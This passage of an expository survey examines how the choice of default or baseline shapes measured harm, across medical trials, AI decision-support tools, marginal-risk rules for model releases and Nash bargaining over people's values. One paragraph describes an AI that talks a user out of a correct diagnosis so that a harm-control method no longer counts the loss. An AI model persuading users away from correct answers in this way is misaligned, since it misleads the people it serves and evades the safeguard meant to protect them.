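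The two definitions also differ in how easily a computer can apply them. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that checking for harm becomes intractable in large models, because it involves searching through alternatives and sets of variables to hold fixed, but they expect real cases to need only a few variables. Richens and colleagues note that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

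### Neutral, past and non-comparative baselines

Immerman argues that a good baseline must be neutral. The counterfactual account fails in preemption cases because it compares one injury with a worse one. The obvious definition of a neutral event, as one that neither helps nor harms, is circular. Immerman thinks the circularity is acceptable in a test for theories of harm, but a program couldn't calculate harm from such a definition. He proposes instead that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. This baseline is close to the no-op in an impact measure.

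But agents often do several things at once. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) gives the example of a man who kicks someone hard while singing them a nice song. Suppose the kick is worth −10 to the victim and the song 4. The victim's total is −6, which is worse than nothing, so Immerman's account implies that the singing is harmful. If the kick is softer, worth −4, and the song is better, worth 10, the account implies that the kick is harmless.

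One repair is to compare doing only the action in question with doing nothing. But suppose someone injects another person with two chemicals that cause great pleasure together but great pain separately. On this account, each injection is harmful, even though the person who receives both feels only pleasure. So a baseline for one action must also specify what happens to the agent's other actions.

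Other philosophers try to do without a counterfactual baseline. On Elizabeth Harman's non-comparative account, someone who causes another person pain, disease, disability or death harms them, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared. The account correctly counts Alice's punch as harm even when it prevents Eve's attack with a bat. But Richens and colleagues object that people can suffer harm without ending up in a bad state, as when a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings. Matthew Hanser makes the same point with an injury that reduces a Nobel Prize winner's mental ability from exceptional to very good.

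Hanser's own account is based on events. A person suffers a basic harm when they lose some of a basic good, and a higher-level harm when something prevents them from receiving a benefit. This distinguishes the lottery winner from someone who never won. But the account identifies only that a person has suffered harm, not who or what caused it, so it couldn't separate deaths caused by treatment 2 from deaths caused by the disease. "Preventing" a benefit also seems to bring back a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

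*What it means for an event to harm* combines causation with a historical baseline, the person's earlier condition. The pedestrian is a difficult case for any such account, because the push causes them to be worse off than they were a moment before. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg instead analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being, which they consider better than both the counterfactual and the causal accounts.

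### When the person would not have existed

Choosing a default does not always give the comparison a definite result. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals leaves it indeterminate where any event falls between terribly harmful and highly beneficial for a person. The formula of Richens and colleagues reduces this problem by weighting each possible outcome by its probability, so a freak outcome has little influence. But the weighting works only if every outcome has a utility for the person.

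Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with a painful lifelong condition, whose life will still be worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, from a different egg and sperm. If she conceives now, does she harm the child she has? Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

With waiting as the default, the formula requires the child's utility in a world where that child never exists. If there is no such number, the harm is undefined. If the designer sets it at 0 and the child's actual life is worth 0.6, the harm is 0, as it is for any life worth living. Joel Feinberg accepted a similar conclusion in his work on "wrongful life" lawsuits, which are brought on behalf of severely disabled children over their own births. He held that such a child is worse off for having been born only if it would be rational to prefer never having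 existed.

Harman's account implies the opposite, because the mother's choice causes the child's pain. Molly Gardner proposes a related solution using what Beckers and colleagues call a causal-counterfactual account. On this account, the mother harms the child if her choice caused a condition without which the child would be better off, regardless of whether the child would have been better off if she had waited.

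The conditions of Beckers and colleagues can also give a verdict, though applying them here is somewhat strained. If d is the utility of a healthy life, H1 holds. For H2, we hold "this child exists" fixed, change the mother's choice to waiting, and get the same child in good health, so her choice harms the child. Her choice isn't strict harm if never existing counts as worse than the child's actual life, and H3 can't be evaluated if never existing has no utility. However, the calculation uses a biologically impossible outcome, and the verdict changes if the modeller leaves that outcome out.

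### Choosing the default to suit the verdict

People with an interest in the verdict may also help choose the default. The treatment example shows how much the choice can matter once a patient has died. Each figure is the probability that the patient would have survived under the default.

| What the doctor did | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gave treatment 2 | Treatment 2, as the guidelines require | 0 |
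| Gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
| Gave no treatment | No treatment | 0 |
| Gave no treatment | Treatment 1, as the guidelines require | 0.6 |

Duty of care explains why the last two rows differ. Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default for a bystander, who has no duty to the patient, and the required treatment as the default for a doctor who neglects a duty to treat. If a hospital persuaded a court that it had no duty to a patient, the measured harm would fall from 0.6 to 0, even though what happened to the patient would be the same.

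Standard practice is easier to influence, because the people judged by it often help to set it. Sawant and Stensrud define counterfactual harm as a comparison with the existing standard of care. If a hospital makes treatment 2 its standard and judges its doctors against it, no death from an allergic reaction counts as harm. Customs can shift in the same way. A customer who never tips at a favourite restaurant may eventually claim that the waiters there had no reason to expect a tip.

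A manufacturer can get a similar result by limiting the options. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer programmed the car to choose only between hitting the fence and carrying on, because the crash is 8 seconds away and it assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. Carrying on would have injured Bob more severely, so the car harms him but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the harm is strict. The manufacturer has a stake in leaving that option out, since the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland have recommended that manufacturers be responsible for such crashes instead of drivers.

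One safeguard is to have someone other than the agent set the default and the list of options before anything goes wrong. Another is to calculate the harm under several defaults. A hospital that uses treatment 2 could still report a harm of 0 relative to its own guidelines, but it would also have to report 0.5 for each death relative to no treatment. If it used treatment 1 and made that its guideline, both figures would be 0, because no patient who dies after treatment 1 would have survived untreated.

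## Estimating harm from data and updating the default

The harm figures for the two treatments came from a model in which the numbers of robust and allergic patients were given. A hospital has to estimate harm from trials and records. Even a perfect randomised trial leaves the amount of harm uncertain, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it.

### What a trial reveals about harm

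Suppose a very large trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. The researchers assigned patients at random, so 50% of the whole population would survive if no one were treated, and 80% would survive if everyone were. The treatment harms a patient who would survive without it but dies with it. At most 20% of patients can be in this group, since only 20% die with treatment. The group may also be empty, if everyone who dies with treatment would have died anyway. The table gives the two extremes for 100 patients.

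| | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 30 |
| Survive only with treatment | 30 | 50 |
| Survive only without treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 patients survive with treatment and 50 survive without it. A larger trial would estimate these two rates more precisely, but it couldn't separate one column from the other. In general, if p<sub>0</sub> is the survival rate without treatment and p<sub>1</sub> the rate with it, the harmed share h satisfies

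max(0, p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) ≤ h ≤ min(p<sub>0</sub>, 1 − p<sub>1</sub>)

Researchers can narrow the range by making an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) considers the case in which the outcomes are not negatively correlated, so that people who would survive untreated are at least as likely as others to survive with treatment. The harmed share is then at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The assumption is often plausible, because healthier people tend to do better with or without treatment. But an allergy that mainly affected healthier patients would violate it, and the trial wouldn't detect the violation.

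More information about the patients can help without any such assumption. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In one group, treatment raises survival from 90% to 100%, so it kills nobody. In the other, it raises survival from 10% to 60%, so it can kill at most the 10% who would have survived untreated. The overall survival rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with it, but we now know that treatment kills at most 5% of all patients. Sawant and Stensrud caution that such information doesn't guarantee an exact figure, and they expect it to help less when there are more than two possible outcomes.

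The same limit applies to inferring from an AI's behaviour how much harm the AI believes it is doing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* argues that an observer can only give a range for this belief, even if the AI correctly predicts the average result of every action. With survival rates of 50% and 80%, the paper's definition of harm implies a range of 0 to 20%. The formula printed in its theorem would give 30% to 50%, which is the range for the share of patients who survive either way, so it appears to be a mistake.

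### The case for comparing averages

Interventionist harm avoids this uncertainty because it depends only on average outcomes, which trials measure. The treatment in the example raises survival by 30 percentage points, so it does no interventionist harm whichever column of the table is correct.

When the only outcomes are survival and death, the two approaches often recommend the same thing. The share of patients who benefit minus the share harmed is 30 points in both columns, so a doctor who weighs benefit and harm equally can ignore the difference between the columns. The approaches can diverge once harm has extra weight. If one harmed patient counts as much as w patients who benefit, and h is the share harmed, the treatment is worth giving when 0.3 ≥ (w − 1) · h. For any w up to 2.5, this holds even if h is 20%. Above 2.5, the decision depends on h, which can't be determined from the trial.

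Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think doctors should try to find that number. Scauda and colleagues describe Mueller and Pearl's much-debated example, in which a treatment reduces the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of the women and harms none, but among the men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived.

Mueller and Pearl get exact figures by adding data from outside the trial. For example, suppose that 70 of every 100 men would choose the treatment if free to choose, and that 49 of these survive with it. The other 30 would refuse it, and 21 of them survive without it. A trial finds that 49 of every 100 men survive with treatment and 21 without. The men who choose treatment account for all 49 treated survivors, so none of the men who refuse it could have survived it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose it could have survived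 without it. The treatment therefore saves 49 of every 100 men and would kill 21.

Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn criticise this example, as do Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud. According to Sawant and Stensrud, both pairs found interventionist ways to express ideas about harm that Mueller and Pearl had thought impossible to express that way. The numbers above suggest how. A doctor can ask each man whether he would choose the treatment, then compare average survival with and without it, separately for those who want it and those who don't. This doesn't require knowing what would have happened to any individual. The averages favour treating only the men who want it, and 70 of 100 men then survive, compared with 49 if the doctor treats everyone.

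This reply depends on having a question that separates the men who would benefit from those who would die. Without one, the averages for men and women are equally good, and a doctor who relies on them has no reason to treat either group first. Scauda and colleagues think it uncontroversial that women should come first if there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Interventionist harm can't justify treating women first unless the utility function already includes that priority.

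### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud's own objection to counterfactual harm requires at least three options. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), using the rank as the utility.

| Treatment | Outcomes, with rank | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
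| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Doctors start with no treatment and switch whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms. A first trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Half the patients recover and are better off for being treated. The other half develop resistant disease and are better off only if they would have died untreated, which is true of at most 1/6 of all patients. Strong antibiotics therefore benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so the doctors adopt them.

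A second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Half the patients would have developed extensively resistant disease on strong antibiotics, and all of them do better on weak ones. The other half would have recovered with side effects, and they do better only if they recover without side effects on the weak ones, which is again true of at most 1/6 of all patients. Switching to weak antibiotics benefits between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so the doctors switch again.

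With weak antibiotics, 5/6 of patients develop multidrug-resistant disease. Those among them who would have died untreated make up at most 1/6 of all patients. The rest would still have had latent tuberculosis, which is better than multidrug-resistant disease. So between 2/3 and 5/6 of all patients are worse off than if the doctors had never treated anyone, even though the doctors followed their rule at every step. The rule permits this because strong antibiotics became the default after the first switch, so nobody compared the second switch with no treatment.

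Average utility stays at 3.5 throughout, so neither switch does interventionist harm. A ranking by average utility can't be circular once the utilities are fixed, but it depends on which utilities are chosen. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that they built the example to produce a circular ranking, although it doesn't depend on an unusual relationship between the outcomes. Their trials can also conflict with a more cautious rule. If one harmed patient counted for more than two who benefited, the doctors would reject both switches.

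The doctors' rule also leaves out the size of each gain or loss. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues includes it and wouldn't allow these switches. With any λ above zero, an agent changes treatment only if average utility rises by more than λ times the expected harm. Here average utility doesn't rise, so the agent keeps whichever treatment it started with.

This holds more generally if the causal model and utilities stay the same. Each switch has to raise average utility, so the agent can never return to a treatment it has abandoned. A person's loss between the first treatment and the last can't exceed the sum of their losses along the way, so the penalties for a series of switches add up to at least the penalty for switching directly. If the agent accepts every step, it would accept the direct switch too, so moving the default doesn't let it evade the penalty.

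### Keeping the default fixed

For a rule that only counts patients, the obvious reply to the tuberculosis example is to keep the original default of no treatment. Strong antibiotics then still pass, and weak antibiotics fail. The table shows the share of patients each treatment harms under three fixed defaults, calculated from the same outcomes.

| Fixed default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by strong antibiotics | Harmed by weak antibiotics |
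|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 |

Each row gives a consistent ranking, and the uncertainty about individual patients doesn't affect the order. But each default comes first in its own row, so the doctors still need a reason to choose one row over the others.

They may also have good reasons to change the default later. Once an effective drug exists, a hospital that still used no treatment as its default would judge a new drug beneficial even if it saved only half as many people. The hospital would overlook the patients it could have saved with the existing drug.

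### Methods that limit harm

To limit harm in practice, researchers usually choose a default and then add an assumption about what they can't observe. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, the default is an expert working alone, and an expert who uses the AI's shortlist must choose from it. The method assumes that an expert who would pick the right answer from a list would still pick it if the list were shortened without removing that answer. Under this assumption, the tool does harm only when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer. Designers can count such cases from records of experts working alone, before anyone uses the tool.

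Nobody can test this assumption, because it concerns the same expert facing the same case with two different lists. Experiments can test the weaker assumption that experts do at least as well on average with the shorter list, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose experts working alone are right in 77 of 100 cases, and the shortlist omits the right answer in 4 of those 77. Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 4%. If the shortlist contains the right answer in 20 of the 23 cases that experts get wrong alone, the weaker assumption allows anything from 4% to 24%.

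The main experiment used 32,431 answers from 145 people who had sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories. For each of five image classifiers, the researchers used 10% of the pictures to find shortlist settings that should keep harm below 1% or 5%, then tested those settings on the other 90%, repeating this with 50 random splits. The settings usually stayed within the limit, but every setting that shortened the list caused some harm. On the noisiest pictures, the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit. A second dataset, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used shortlists, showed the same tradeoff between accuracy and harm. The tradeoff almost disappeared with clearer pictures.

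Another design avoids the untestable assumption by asking the human to answer first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes down a set of plausible answers, and the AI returns a revised set. The AI does harm if it drops the correct answer from the expert's set. Both sets are on record, so nobody has to guess what the expert would have proposed.

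In one test with very noisy pictures, the two most common human answers included the correct one 80% of the time. The researchers aimed to drop at most 5% of these correct answers and recover 70% of the ones people had missed, which should give 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%. The revised sets contained the correct answer 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 answers instead of 2. The person making the final decision could still choose the wrong answer from one of these improved sets.

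People may also propose different answers once they know that an AI will revise them. A doctor who used to list two diagnoses might list only the likelier one and rely on the AI to add the other. If the second diagnosis is correct and the AI doesn't add it, the method counts a missed chance to help, although it would have counted the same result as harm if the doctor had still listed both. When Noorani and colleagues simulated people changing how many answers they proposed, the harm rate drifted away from its target if the thresholds were set in advance. A version that adjusted its thresholds after every case stayed close to the target, but it measured harm against people's new proposals, so its default changed whenever their proposals did.

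In a conversation, the AI can move the default by persuading the user to change their answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) lets users decide which of their answers the AI should preserve: the latest, one they have held for two rounds, or any they have ever proposed. Suppose a doctor proposes the right diagnosis, the AI argues against it, and the doctor drops it. If the AI then drops it too, this counts as harm when the rule protects every answer the doctor has proposed, but not when it protects only the latest. Because the method controls the AI's sets of answers but not its arguments, a user who protects only the latest answer has no protection against an AI that talks them out of a correct one.

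*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* fixes a reference action and assumes a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. If the outcomes follow normal distributions with means r and r′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, where r′ and σ′ belong to the reference action, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the new action raises the average outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and 0 if ρ is 1. Trial results would be identical in all three cases, so the paper recommends trying a range of correlations.

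The researchers tested the method on 60 months of data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With harm penalties of 3, 5 or 7 and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 1, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13.0%, and the average outcome fell to between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatments in the original data did worse on both measures, with an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%. The paper reports the same harm rate at all three correlations for the policy that ignored harm, although its formula would normally produce three different figures, so it's hard to judge how much of the reduction depends on the assumed correlation.

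### Limiting the worst case

Scauda and colleagues cap the greatest harm consistent with the trial data. Their default is the policy already in use, and they look for changes that raise the average outcome without exceeding the cap. They prioritize the changes with the highest ratio of average gain to worst-case harm.

In one of their examples, switching to the best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in group 1 and from 55% to 95% in group 2. Group 1 gains more (50 points against 40), but the switch could harm up to 15% of group 1 and at most 5% of group 2. The ratio of gain to maximum possible harm is about 3.3 for group 1 and 8 for group 2, so group 2 should switch first.

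Group 2 also has an intermediate treatment with a 65% success rate. Moving people to it from the worst treatment could harm up to 35% of them, and then moving them to the best treatment could harm another 5%. Moving them directly to the best treatment could harm only 5%. Scauda and colleagues prove that, when there are only two possible outcomes, there is always an optimal change that either moves people straight to the best treatment for their group or leaves them where they are. They call this leapfrogging.

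Scauda and colleagues also reanalysed a breast cancer trial with 987 patients and ten treatment arms. Ranking the possible switches by worst-case harm gave noticeably different priorities from ranking them by average gain. But in simulations with the trial's sample sizes, the method identified only about half of the true top three or top six priorities. They present the results as an illustration, not clinical advice.

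They suggest that regulators could repeat the process as new data and treatments arrive. If each round uses the policy then in force as the default, a cap on the share of people harmed per round doesn't limit the total share harmed. Suppose each round makes 5 people in 100 worse off by 10 units and the other 95 better off by 1, and different people lose each time. Every round stays within a cap of 5% and raises the average by 0.45 units. After ten rounds, 50 people have each lost 10 units once and gained 1 unit nine times, so half the population is worse off than under the original policy. If regulators had kept the original policy as the default, the second round would have exceeded the cap.

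### Counting only the risk that a new AI model adds

An AI safety framework or statute would have a moving default if it counted only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools or rival models already allow. This comparison is sensible for a decision about one release. If people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, and will still be able to, blocking another model prevents little harm and loses whatever good the model would do.

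Over a series of releases, each new model becomes part of the default for the next. In a hypothetical example, a rule lets each model add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. The chance is 1% before anyone releases such a model, and each model adds 0.4 points.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
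| First | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

All five models comply, and the chance of an attack triples. If the default stayed at 1%, the second release would break the rule. The moving default also rewards developers for splitting up their releases. A model that added 1.2 points at once would break the rule, but three models that add 0.4 points each would not. A fee for each point of added risk would remove this incentive, because three fees for 0.4 points add up to one fee for 1.2. As with the harm penalty, splitting a change into steps never reduces the total. Risk could still keep growing as long as developers were willing to pay.

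The wording of such a rule matters when two rival companies have equally dangerous models ready. If each may count models that it expects others to release, both can claim to add no risk, like the two companies whose gate controllers served as each other's baseline. If they may count only models that people can already use, the first company to release has to justify its decision. The second can then match it without adding any measured risk, so the least cautious developer can set the standard for everyone else.

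A fixed default has its own drawbacks. The developer of a sixth model that added nothing would still face a total of 2 points, all from earlier releases. It also gets harder over time to estimate how many attacks there would have been without any of these models. The inaction baseline has the same problem.

A regulator could use both comparisons, limiting the risk each release adds and the total added since a fixed date. With a total limit of 1 point, the first two releases in the table would pass and the third would not. The regulator could still allow a model that added no risk, and could allow others if it lowered the total by requiring stronger safeguards on the models already in use.

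## The disagreement point in bargaining

When parties negotiate as equals, any of them can refuse a proposal, unlike companies whose regulator can impose a default on them. The disagreement point is what each party gets if one of them refuses, and bargaining theorists measure each party's gain from that point.

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d). S is the set of utility pairs the parties can reach by agreement, including agreements to toss a coin between options, and d = (d<sub>A</sub>, d<sub>B</sub>) is the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any agreement in S needs everyone's consent, whereas each party can bring about d alone by saying no. In the survey's main example, a country negotiating to join the European Union has to settle the tariff it will charge on EU goods. If the talks fail,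 it keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union.

### Nash's solution and a rival

Nash's solution is the point in S that gives neither party less than d and maximises the product of their gains:

(u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>) · (u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)

It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The parties never settle on an outcome if another would be better for one and no worse for the other.
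- If swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same utility.
- The agreement doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of anyone's utility scale.
- If some options that the parties did not choose become unavailable, and d stays the same, so does the agreement.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that d is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No pair in S can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a pair and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. S therefore fits inside a symmetric set bounded by the line u<sub>A</sub> + u<sub>B</sub> = 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from the larger set, and the fourth then selects it from S.

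The fourth condition is the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with the condition that new options shouldn't leave a party worse off if they don't raise the most the other party could get. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any agreement acceptable to both.

In one version of the tariff example, the EU's utility is 1 − t and the country's is √t, where t is a tariff between 0 and 1. Both get 0 if the talks fail. Nash's solution is a tariff of 0.33, which gives the EU 67% of its largest possible gain and the country 58%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a tariff of 0.38, which gives each 62%.

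### Dividing a fixed total

Suppose the two farms can grow T tonnes between them if they agree on how to run the gate, and can divide the crop in any way they like. If A takes a tonnes, the product of gains is (a − d<sub>A</sub>)(T − a − d<sub>B</sub>). The two gains add up to a fixed amount, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

a = (T + d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>) / 2

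Each farm gets what it would have without an agreement plus half the surplus, which is T − d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same here, because each farm's largest possible gain is the whole surplus. The table uses T = 12.

| Disagreement point | d | Surplus | Division (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's yields | (5, 6) | 1 | (5.5, 6.5) |
| Gate untouched | (8, 2) | 2 | (9, 3) |
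| Customary schedule | (5, 5) | 2 | (6, 6) |

An agreement adds at most 2 tonnes to any of these baselines, but replacing the customary schedule with the untouched gate moves 3 tonnes from B to A. The farms therefore have more to gain from arguing about d than about the surplus. If each insists on the baseline that gives it the highest fallback, A claims at least 8 tonnes and B at least 6, and no division of 12 tonnes satisfies both.

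Changing the disagreement point d doesn't always change the outcome. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money, and without a deal they keep what they have. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If d were that both ended up with nothing, the same final ownership would still give the highest product of gains. The objects can't be divided, so a small change in d may not be enough to change who gets any of them.

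### Candidates for d

The status quo, the obvious choice of disagreement point, is a good forecast of what follows failed talks only if the parties can go back to it. Even in the tariff example, failed talks don't quite restore it, because the country was a candidate for membership before the talks and is not one afterwards. Sometimes returning to it is impossible. If a drought cuts the farms' joint harvest to 10 tonnes, last year's yields add up to more than that, so no agreement can give both farms more than they had last year.

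Another candidate is the outcome the parties would probably reach without cooperating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents who can't communicate but might still cooperate, because each one's choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. A plausible d is an equilibrium in which each agent does the best it can for its own values, given its beliefs and what the others do. This equilibrium is unique, apart from ties, if each agent's action adds a separate amount to everyone's utility, because an agent's best action then doesn't depend on what the others do. The paper expresses doubt that this is the right d, and also considers a point based on threats.

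Other games can have several equilibria. Suppose that, if the talks fail, each farm can dig its own ditch to the river. If only one digs, it harvests 8 tonnes and the other harvests 2. If neither digs, each harvests 5. If both dig, the bank collapses and each harvests 1. Each farm does better by doing the opposite of the other, so (8, 2) and (2, 8) are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each farm digs with a probability of 3/4 and expects 2.75 tonnes. With T = 12, the three equilibria lead to divisions of (9, 3), (3, 9) and (6, 6), and equilibrium theory alone doesn't determine which one to use. Past behaviour might help to settle it, but farms that have always reached an agreement have no record of what happens without one.

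*Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* instead sets d at what each party can be sure of getting, whatever the other does. A farm that doesn't dig gets at least 2 tonnes, while one that digs may get only 1, so d is (2, 2) and the division is (6, 6). This point is well defined even when there are several equilibria, but it isn't a forecast, because the farms can't both get exactly 2 tonnes. A farm gets that amount only if it doesn't dig and the other does. This choice of d also favours parties who can look after themselves. Animals and people not yet born can secure almost nothing, so their payoffs at d would be close to the lowest possible.

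Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both the non-cooperative outcome, which James Buchanan had proposed, and a point based on threats as the disagreement point. He argues that no one should enter a bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the proviso and bases rights to one's person and property on it. Those rights determine where bargaining starts. He also argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on factors such as entrenched history and unequal technology. If A gets 8 tonnes from an untouched gate only because it has taken B's water for years, the proviso rules out those 8 tonnes as A's starting point.

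Gauthier's starting point still involves a counterfactual. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that whether I worsen your situation depends on what you could expect in my absence. Suppose either farm would harvest 10 tonnes if it had the river to itself. Each then worsens the other's situation by taking any water, and they can't both harvest 10 tonnes when the total is 12. The proviso has an exception for people who would otherwise worsen their own position, so both farms may take some water, but it's hard to see how the exception could determine how much.

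*Liberties, Not Rights* argues that Gauthier's derivation of property rights fails. It reads his principles as leaving people free to use physical materials but giving them few rights against interference. Both farms could then draw water, but neither would be entitled to a particular harvest, so there would be no rights-based d. A designer could take the rights from law or custom instead, but that would give up a goal of contractarians such as Gauthier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want a fair starting point that doesn't rely on independent moral norms.

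The last candidate is the worst possible outcome. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) sets each party's d at the lowest utility it gets in the feasible set. If a flood could destroy both crops, d is (0, 0) and the division is (6, 6). No one has to predict how the parties would behave, but there must be a limit to how bad things can get. For a moral view on which more suffering is always worse, there may be no limit and so no d.

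A division calculated from the worst outcome may also need someone to enforce it, because if A can get 8 tonnes by walking away, it has no reason to accept 6. An AI that decides on behalf of other people might be able to impose such a division, so its designers could choose d as a standard of fairness even when it doesn't accurately predict what would happen without an agreement. They would then have to defend that choice on moral grounds.

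### Bargaining between people's values

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as navigating many partly conflicting sets of values, since there is no single set of human values to find. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, wants future AI systems to respond to everyone's values. In the discussion of the post, John favours something like Nash bargaining, in which people rate outcomes from 1 to 10 and the AI picks the outcome with the highest product of ratings. Multiplying the ratings directly sets the disagreement point d at a rating of 0, just below the lowest rating on the scale.

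A commenter whose team had tried Nash bargaining in a simulated parliament of moral views replied that the results were very sensitive to the default. In the commenter's example, a global worldview gives weight to suffering everywhere, and a local one gives no weight to suffering far away. The table lists the global worldview's gain first.

| | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
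|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option P | (2, 10) | 20 | (10,002, 12) | 120,024 |
| Option Q | (4, 6) | 24 | (10,004, 8) | 80,032 |

An AI that must choose one option picks Q if d is the status quo and P if d is the worst outcome, because the product depends on proportional changes in each worldview's gain. If gains are measured from the status quo, switching from P to Q doubles the global worldview's gain and reduces the local one's by 40%. If they are measured from the worst outcome, the switch raises the global worldview's gain by 0.02% and reduces the local one's by a third. The worldview with the most to lose in the worst outcome therefore has less bargaining power when that outcome is the baseline.

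In the example, P wins whenever the worst outcome is more than 2 units below the status quo for the global worldview, so the reversal doesn't depend on a number as large as 10,000. The threshold is 2 because the worst outcome is 2 units below the status quo for the local worldview.

An AI that maximised the sum of utilities would pick P whatever d was. But adding utilities requires a common unit, and the sum can be largest at an outcome that leaves someone below d. The product doesn't require a common unit, because if all the global worldview's utilities were multiplied by 100, both products would be 100 times larger and their ranking would stay the same. Nash bargaining therefore lets a designer avoid comparing different people's utilities, but it makes the choice of d much more important.

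The commenter's team, which was dividing a budget, first set the default at what each worldview would achieve by spending its own share. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, similarly starts by giving each moral theory resources in proportion to how likely a person thinks it is to be true. The team found good compromises hard to reach with that default, because each worldview often had a project that suited it well. When the team used a neutral zero as the default, it got compromises, but many of the worldviews would have done better by their own standards if they had kept their share.

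For example, suppose two worldviews get (10, 10) by spending separately and (8, 14) from a joint project. If d is (0, 0), the product of their gains is 112 for the joint project and 100 for separate spending, so the project wins. If d is instead the separate-spending outcome, (10, 10), the first worldview would lose 2 units by joining, so it vetoes the project.

Other defaults favour other groups. If the default is no future, anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence, would have little reason to accept any alternative. People who like things as they are could hold out in the same way if the default is more of the same. John agreed that defaults are a problem, especially with many people, and expected that a workable method would have to sacrifice someone, or one of the properties it should ideally have.

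### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same mathematics to one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and p<sub>i</sub> is the person's credence in theory i. The person should choose the option that maximises

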